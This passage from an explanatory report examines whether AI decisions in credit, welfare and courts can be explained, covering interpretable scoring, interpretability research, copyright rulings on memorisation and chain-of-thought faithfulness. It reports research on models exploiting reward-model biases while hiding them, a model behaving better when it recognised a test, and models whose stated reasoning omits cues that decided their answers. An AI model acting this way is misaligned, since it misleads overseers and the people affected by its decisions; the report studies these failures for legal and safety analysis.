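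Leonelli thinks that, for language models, Rudin's choice is no longer available in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes limiting what the language model does. In his example of a benefit claim, it extracts facts such as employment status, income, residency and contributions from the documents. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, then does the reasoning. Experts specify the diagram in advance. If the extracted facts contradict each other, the network prompts the language model to recheck the documents.

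This design has several unsolved problems, above all how to translate ordinary language into the diagram's variables. But its unreadable part, the language model, produces statements that people can check. A claimant who sees "employment ended in March" can compare it with her contract without knowing how the model arrived at it. Many decisions about credit and benefits rest on facts already in a table, so the difficulty with free text doesn't justify using a black box in those decisions.

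### If applicants know the rules

Companies and authorities often object that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy.

SCHUFA's criteria only partly meet this standard. Paying bills on time earns someone points and makes her a better risk, but the woman who postpones getting a credit card gains points without becoming more reliable. vzbv also reports that consumers feel forced to adapt their behaviour to the score, such as by not switching to a cheaper provider. Gaming of this kind does lenders little harm, since applicants can't easily hide missed payments, but it costs consumers money.

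The objection is stronger for fraud detection. If an authority checks only claims above 5,000 euros, a fraudster who knows this will claim 4,900. The authority can still use a readable model and show it only to a judge, much as the EU's Court of Justice allowed for the screening of air passengers. A confidential model is far more useful to a judge if it has ten rules than if it has ten million weights.

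### Trade secrets

Rudin sees commercial interest as the biggest obstacle. Nobody can charge much for a three-rule list that anyone can copy, so companies have a reason to sell something complicated or keep it secret. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public.

Some companies, such as SCHUFA, don't need to keep their formulas secret. A competitor could quickly copy SCHUFA's points table, but not its records on about 68 million people. Publishing the formula does more damage to a company that sells only the formula, but for a court system that is a reason to commission its own model rather than accept one that defendants can't examine.

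### Readable and still unfair

The Florida rule list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has never committed an offence. It predicts no arrest for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone who reads the first rule can see this discrimination, but being visible doesn't make it lawful. Rudin notes that sex is an optional input, so the developers could leave it out and measure how much accuracy falls.

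Indirect disadvantages take a little more work to find. According to Biallo, SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but a 22-year-old who took out a bank contract and a credit card on his eighteenth birthday has had them for only four years. He gets 23 of the 69 points for the bank contract and at most 59 of the 81 for the card, so he is at least 68 points short of the maximum however well he manages his money. He can calculate this disadvantage without a lawsuit or access to the model.

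### Too many rules to follow

Simple rules become unreadable when there are too many. Rudin warns that older methods may produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, and she cites the psychological finding that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. SCHUFA's twelve criteria exceed that limit, but a consumer can add them up one at a time on paper.

A decision tree that asks each loan applicant ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points. An applicant can follow her own ten answers to the result and see how her case was decided. A regulator who wants to know how the tree treats young people might have to examine all 1,024 end points. A law that merely required lenders to use decision trees would therefore help the applicant more than the regulator, and if the tree asked her a hundred questions, it might not help her much either.

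## Can the internal workings of large neural networks be read well enough for legal use?

A lender with twenty facts about each customer can switch to a model that people can read, but a welfare office that uses a language model to review medical reports and letters has no such alternative. If a claimant disputes how the model processed her file, someone may have to examine the network itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are developing ways to do this.

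### From activations to features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these numbers, called *activations*, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The activations differ with every input, although the model's weights stay the same after training. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, each with 2,304 activations per token, so processing a 1,000-token report produces about 60 million activations.

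Most of these numbers have no single meaning, because the same number may rise for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mix of numbers.

Suppose a network has only two numbers per token and represents debts as (1, 0), divorce as (0, 1) and illness as (0.6, 0.8). The first number rises for both debts and illness, so it can't be labelled with a single concept. The network can still distinguish the three concepts as long as they rarely occur together.

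A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover the concepts. It converts the activations x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises any difference between x̂ and the original. The second term adds up the entries of z, which favours descriptions that use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of z belongs to a *feature*, which has its own direction.

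If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with illness at 1, or with debts at 0.6 and divorce at 0.8. The penalty is λ for the first option and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours illness. That is correct for a letter about illness. But a letter about debts and divorce in those proportions would produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would incorrectly set illness to 1. The objective rewards short descriptions, and researchers have to assume that these are also true.

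The features a neural network learns in training don't come with names. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they can get the name wrong even in arithmetic. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which they first mistook for a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels for subtler behavior, such as refusing a request, to be worse.

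### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features shows what a network represents, but a court usually wants to know what the network did. To trace what a network does, Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the computations of the network's neurons. They then substituted it for the neurons to produce a *replacement model* made of features.

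The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it got wrong, as blocks of unexplained activity called *error nodes*. The output then matches the original exactly. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, in which an arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength:

A = aₛ × w

One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 5 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 2 to that feature. A short prompt can produce millions of these contributions, which are drawn as arrows. A program removes the least influential arrows, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

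*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continued with "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and led to "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed, so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

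The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself:

1. They suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals.
2. They suppressed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku continued with something other than a capital.
3. They replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

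The swap is the best evidence, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is closer to a legal dispute. It used a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised for mentioning them. One supposed bias favoured telling people to call 911 whenever the subject was law, and another favoured urging them to vote. After the model listed some top law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations mentioned calling 911 and 56% encouraged voting. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features related to the biases, the shares fell to 6% and zero.

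A discrimination claimant would want this kind of evidence, which shows that a hidden factor changed the output and by how much. But the researchers already knew what had gone into the training, while a claimant's expert would start with only a suspicion.

### How much do the graphs miss?

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computed.

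When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without the added corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The original was a small research model, and the prompts were chosen to exclude easy predictions. For Haiku, the features failed to reconstruct 21.7% of the neurons' output, by a normalised measure of error. The missing output is sometimes needed to explain what a model did. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. The researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, which represents output the features failed to reconstruct.

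The method also leaves out *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, so the graph shows which information moved but not why. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with three dates to choose from, and correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features marking option B as correct but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. A model reading a forty-page benefit file has to find the few passages that matter, so attention is probably important in many of the cases that would reach a court.

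A graph that reproduces the output may still describe the wrong mechanism. The researchers tested this by making the same change in the replacement model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

### Probes and random features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with the practical task of detecting prompts from users who intended harm. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, as a simple credit model does with an applicant's data. The probe learns its weights from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

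The probe was nearly perfect, even on types of disguised request that were missing from its training examples. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

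The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data, which was that harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods for finding such flaws.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual measures could tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so they appeared to work reasonably well by the usual measure.

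Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions of the features or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well their features could be interpreted, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of changing the model's output by editing features, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

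An expert who tells a court that a feature "passed the standard tests" has therefore given it very little information. For each feature an expert relies on, the court should ask for a comparison with random features and a check of specific predictions about the network's output. The Dallas experiment included such checks and used a different kind of network, so these results don't refute it.

### Looking inside before release

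Interpretability has had some success in safety work, where following a false lead does little harm. In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden goal, without telling them what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed. The successful teams relied partly on searching the training data, so access to the weights alone does not explain their success.

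Anthropic also used interpretability to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The model often behaved well in tests while remarking that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so the ordinary results had been somewhat too favourable. Anthropic chose what to examine and publish, so these findings differ from evidence that an opposing party can challenge.

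### What would an expert witness have to show?

American federal courts assess expert methods under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists accept it. Courts in continental Europe more often appoint their own expert, as the Vienna court did for CK's credit score, but the parties can challenge that expert's report on similar grounds.

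For a decision made with a language model, the court would want a stated error rate, a result that the other side's expert can repeat, access to the model that was used, and findings about the decision in dispute. The table compares three methods by these standards.

| | Attribution graph | Linear probe | Rerunning the case with one fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Unknown | Measurable on labelled examples | Measurable by repeating the runs |
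| Repeatable by the other side | In part, because people label and group the features | Yes, with the same examples | Yes |
| Access needed | Weights | Activations, and so usually the weights | The same version of the model, but not its weights |
| Relevance to the decision | Covers one token of one output | Shows that information is present, not that the model used it | Shows whether the fact changed this result |

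The "quarter of the prompts" figure measures how often an expert finds a graph satisfying, not how often the graph is wrong. If an expert drew graphs for 100 disputed decisions and found 25 of them satisfying, the court would still need to know how many of those 25 were wrong, and nobody has measured that. Researchers could measure it by hiding known rules in many models and counting how often an expert who has not seen the rules identifies them correctly. One game with four teams is far too small to establish an error rate.

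A public authority could hardly give the detailed explanations that France's Constitutional Council requires by using a method that usually yields no satisfactory account.

Outsiders can now repeat some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. A related library, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. Two experts might still disagree if each trained a separate autoencoder. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. The parties would have to agree on one set of features in advance, or show that their conclusions hold for both sets.

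A welfare office that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have the model's weights, so it cannot hand them over. The company that has them may be in another country and not a party to the case. It may also have withdrawn the version that processed the claimant's file. An order to disclose the weights would then come too late, unless the office's contract had required the company to keep them.

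Relevance is a problem because a graph explains the choice of a single token. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", one graph may cover the decision. If it writes a 300-word assessment first, the decision may depend on hundreds of earlier tokens, each with its own graph.

A probe might detect a claimant's sex from the activations with 99% accuracy simply because the file contains her first name. That accuracy would not show that her sex affected the result.

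No current method of interpreting a large network meets all of the court's requirements. These methods are probably most useful for telling an expert what to test. If a graph suggests that the claimant's nationality mattered, the expert can change the nationality in her file, run each version 200 times and compare how often each is refused. The court can then rely on that comparison even if the graph was wrong.

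### What courts have decided about a model's contents

Courts in copyright cases have already had to rule on what is inside a neural network. If a model contains a copy of a song or a photograph, the company that offers it may be liable for that copy as well as for anything a user generates.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

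On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced the models "reproducibly contained" the lyrics and treated this as copying under copyright law. The court did not need to find out which weights held the lyrics to reach this conclusion.

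A few verbatim answers are strong evidence that a model has memorised a verse, provided that the prompt did not contain the verse and the chatbot did not look it up online. A passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the token probabilities of memorised text as "often close to 100%". If each of 40 tokens in a verse has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the whole verse about two times in three. At 50% per token, it will do so about once in a trillion attempts.

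The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its outputs. Compliance with this order could be harder to check than the infringement was to prove. OpenAI could block the outputs with a filter and leave the model unchanged, and someone who only types prompts could not tell. An expert with access to the unfiltered model could enter the first line of a song and read the probabilities the model assigns to the next tokens, without having to interpret the model's internal features.

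OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reports that it was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a similar case against the music generator Suno. That judgment was not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly.

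The High Court in London reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) adds that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but they held only learned patterns and features.

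The courts in the Getty and GEMA cases disagree less about neural networks than it seems. Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty argued that it was enough if making the weights would have infringed copyright in Britain. The judge rejected this because the weights themselves had to be a copy to count as an infringing copy. She therefore never had to assess the kind of evidence that GEMA presented in Munich.

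In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using captions from the pictures that occurred most often in its training data, and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. A model may therefore contain a few works and not millions of others. Generating a copy of a work proves that the model contains it, but failing to generate one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because another prompt might have produced a copy.

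Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The High Court said the point under appeal, the meaning of "infringing copy", has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Even a win on this point would not establish that anyone had found Getty's photographs in the weights.

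### Fund the research or test the behaviour?

Governments have mostly supported interpretability with money and have not required companies to use it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That same month, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research, including interpretability. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for much more work on interpretability and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He cited mortgage decisions as an example of a use the law blocks because nobody can explain the models.

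The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who rely on medical AI should care more about whether it has proved accurate and reliable than about how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they could see its effects. By this reasoning, a welfare office that uses a neural network should have to publish error rates for different groups of claimants, but would not have to explain the network's features. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to police face recognition software.

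In most disputes about a single decision, it is currently better to demand testing than access to a model's internals, because the methods exist and a judge can understand the results. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it represented a situation as a test, so regulators who assess a new model before release have good reason to want access to its internals too. This is less of a concern for a claimant's expert, because a real case file with one date changed doesn't look like a test.

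## Is a language model's own account of its reasoning an explanation?

A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans can have the same model write the refusal letters. Within seconds, the model can cite the bank's lending rule and apply it to the applicant's income. Someone has to translate a SHAP chart into words, but the letter already has the form that Górski wants legal reasons to take. An agency with thousands of refusals to explain will be tempted to send such letters unchanged.

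Researchers often rely on such text too. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers that used a *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. By their count, 21.7% relied on that text to show how the model reached its result. But a model can write a fluent justification for almost any refusal, whatever caused the refusal.

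### Three texts that read alike

The bank could base its letter on the model's chain of thought, on an account it requests from the model after the decision, or on a summary of another system's output.

A chain of thought can accurately describe a model's reasoning because the model uses what it writes. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so a sum in one line can be used to calculate a result three lines later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. Written reasoning can also be "performative", meaning the model has already reached its answer and keeps writing. A model probably needs the written steps to work through a means test with fourteen deductions, but not to refuse credit to someone with a long record of unpaid loans.

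A model's written steps may be useful and still leave out part of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm, but uses the correct length, 13 cm, when it adds up the sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different total, so part of the calculation is missing from them. If an account of a benefits decision had the same flaw, the claimant could spend weeks disputing a figure that had no effect on the decision.

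*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that a model asked to explain an answer afterwards has to justify it without changing it. Because the explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have caused the answer. It may still be correct, but it may also describe how people usually do the task. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When they asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

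Models are also unreliable when asked what would have changed their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that they tended to propose changes so large that they trivially worked, and that their statements could otherwise be misleading. Changes that large don't help the person affected, such as a refused borrower who is told that an income of 20,000 euros a month would have been enough.

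If a conventional credit model made the decision, the language model only has to put that model's feature attributions into words. This is the easiest text to check. Suppose SHAP attributes 30 points against the applicant to her arrears and 15 to her debts, and 5 points in her favour to her eight years at the same address. If the letter lists her address among the reasons for refusal, a clerk can find the mistake by comparing the letter with the SHAP values. But if the SHAP values misdescribe how the credit model reached its decision, a letter that summarises them perfectly will also be wrong.

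### Planting a cue

Researchers can't yet compare a chain of thought line by line with a network's activations, so they usually test it from the outside:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the one the cue favours.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the cue.

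If adding a cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and 50 of the 200 chains of thought mention the cue, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 150 give a different reason for an answer that the cue caused.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one experiment, they put the correct option in the same position in all of the prompt's example multiple-choice questions, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options but contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

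Those models wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

Newer results are higher but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with public weights and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Disclosure also varied by kind of cue, and the models disclosed only 53.9% of the cues that appealed to the user's opinion. Small differences between models mean little because three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

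These rates are for the chain of thought, but an applicant normally receives only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, only the chain of thought mentioned the cue, and in 11.8%, neither the chain of thought nor the answer did. The answer therefore omitted the cue in about two-thirds of cases. If a bank lets a model write its letters to applicants, its logs may contain a more accurate account of the model's reasoning than the letters do.

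The usual test also puts the cue in the user's message, whereas a welfare office's model would find most of its information in documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared the two situations on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cues showed which side the user preferred, and between 43% and 58% of answers followed them. When the cue came from a retrieved document rather than the user's message, all 15 models were less likely to state that they were adapting the answer to the user. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

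An office that instructs the model to name its sources may not solve this problem. When Gema and colleagues tried such an instruction, the gap between messages and documents narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models followed more cues in the user's message without saying so.

Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought that omits the planted cue may still be right about everything else, though that doesn't help an applicant if the omitted factor decided her case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that planted cues fool newer models less often, which leaves the tests fewer cases to measure.

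*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

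### One sentence about religion

Real applications contain cues that no researcher planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on 2,500 invented loan applications and changed one attribute at a time. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version and approved the other, without giving religion as a ground for either decision. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the loan.

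Either text would be acceptable as a letter, and someone who read only one would have no reason to doubt it. Across all the applications, Claude approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the change had reversed the decision. Five of the seven models favoured women by about two percentage points, usually without citing sex.

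Effects of this size leave most decisions unchanged, so most letters would not omit a factor of this kind that changed the decision. The direction of an effect is also uncertain, because another language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended attribute.

An account can also mention a factor and still be untrue. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count that as a mention, whether or not the disclaimer is correct.

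A court could use their method partly because they measured how often it fails. They instructed a model to apply 40 known biases without stating them, and the method found 34.

### Useful on average

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of models' own explanations. They asked whether reading one helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and measured the benefit as:

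(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation achieves 9 of the 30 points of possible improvement, or 30%. The observers were five other language models. Across the 18 models tested, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, so they contained information about how the models decide.

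But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although the neutral-sounding principle it had given implied driving on.

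A model's own account might be more useful if the model knew something about its decisions that an outsider could not learn from its answers. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations other models had written for the same answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The experiments differ too much to settle whether models have this kind of self-knowledge, but even the favourable result suggests that a bank's model would explain its decisions only slightly better than another model could.

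### The letter cites income

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a woman a loan without any human involvement. The letter it writes reads, "Your monthly income of 2,100 euros is too low for the instalments." Her lawyer persuades a court to have an expert run the application again, 200 times in each version:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 188 |
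| Income 300 euros higher | 181 |
| Same income, postcode from a richer district | 22 |

Income is a legitimate ground, and a loan officer might have refused her for the same reason. But *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and the refusal depended almost entirely on her postcode. The letter fails that test even if the bank copied the stated reason in good faith from the chain of thought. She may also spend a year trying to earn more when another 300 euros would hardly help.

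The case is harder if an extra 1,500 euros a month would also have got her the loan. Her income then did count, so the letter is accurate but incomplete. It should still fail, because the Court of Justice wants people to be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The letter omits her postcode, the factor she has the best grounds to contest, since a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin.

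The second row of the table follows *Position* (2026), which describes changing the factors cited as decisive in a model's reasoning to see whether the answer also changes. The bank could run this check before sending any letter. It would catch a stated reason that made no difference, but not an omitted reason such as the postcode, which the expert found only because somebody thought of trying it.

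### Officials rationalise too

People also give false accounts of their reasons, often sincerely. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings, unaware that they were identical. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. One could conclude that a legal system that accepts loan officers' letters explaining their decisions should accept such letters from a model.

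However, a lawyer can test an official's letter by questioning the official under oath about how she treated other applicants from the same district, and by confronting her with her notes and emails. The risk of losing her job or being prosecuted for lying gives her a reason to be careful when she writes the letter. Questioning a model only produces more text of the kind in dispute, and no penalty deters it from giving a false answer.

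On the other hand, an expert can rerun a model's disputed decision with only the postcode changed, whereas nobody can make an official forget a file and decide it again. To study discrimination by employers, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 invented CVs. They reported in 2004 that CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. This was strong evidence about employers as a group, but it could not show why a particular employer had rejected a particular person.

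Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the results of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed two variables in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such changes, cost one or two dollars in computing. A lawsuit would add expert and legal fees. The expert would also need the bank's instructions to the model and every document it retrieved, because any of these could contain the decisive cue.

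Rerunning the model is a better way to find out what caused a refusal than cross-examining an official. But it doesn't give the applicant a person who must answer for the decision. If her postcode decided the case, a bank employee has to defend using it or withdraw the refusal, and can't do either by pointing to a letter the model wrote.

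## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A refusal letter can state the true reason for a decision and still be useless to its recipient. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation. Experiments with people who receive explanations have often contradicted that intuition.

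The law relies on explanations to help two groups. People affected by a decision need them to decide whether to contest it. Reviewers, such as loan officers or caseworkers, need them to notice when the model is wrong, as they are expected to do under the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

### A reason with nothing in it

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany read official letters refusing three invented requests: an asylum seeker's to move to a centre near his sister, a mother's for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's to take a master's course. Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

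Each participant saw one of five kinds of reason. The examples here are from the request for a daycare place, but the gains combine all three requests. They are in points on a seven-point fairness scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Kind of reason | What the mother learned | Gain if an official decided | Gain if a machine decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only that the office had refused her | – | – |
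| Empty | The office follows the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centres she chose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | The centres she chose have no free place | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The empty reason gave the mother no information, since every office is supposed to follow the regulations. It still produced about a quarter of the gain from a causal reason when the machine made the decision, and almost half when the official did. When an official turned down the graduate, the empty reason produced about the same gain as the individual reasons.

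Ellen Langer and colleagues found something similar in 1978, when they had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of those waiting agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". For twenty pages, this empty reason had no effect, but a real one still helped. People who have lost a benefit may therefore read a letter more critically than volunteers do.

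Individual reasons improved the machine's fairness ratings more than the official's. Participants always rated the machine as less fair, but the gap fell from about 0.5 points to about 0.2 when the letter discussed the case itself. The same pattern may hold in courts. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing or a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap.

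In *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025), 921 people imagined that an AI or a human recruiter had turned them down for a job. Those given an explanation that compared them with other candidates on objective criteria rated the outcome, the process and their treatment as fairer, whether an AI or a human had decided. Earlier research on human recruiters suggests that this works because applicants who learn that the successful candidate was better qualified find it harder to imagine having got the job. But a discrimination claim begins with the thought that one could have got the job, so such explanations could also stop some applicants from making a justified claim.

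### Fewer appeals, but which ones?

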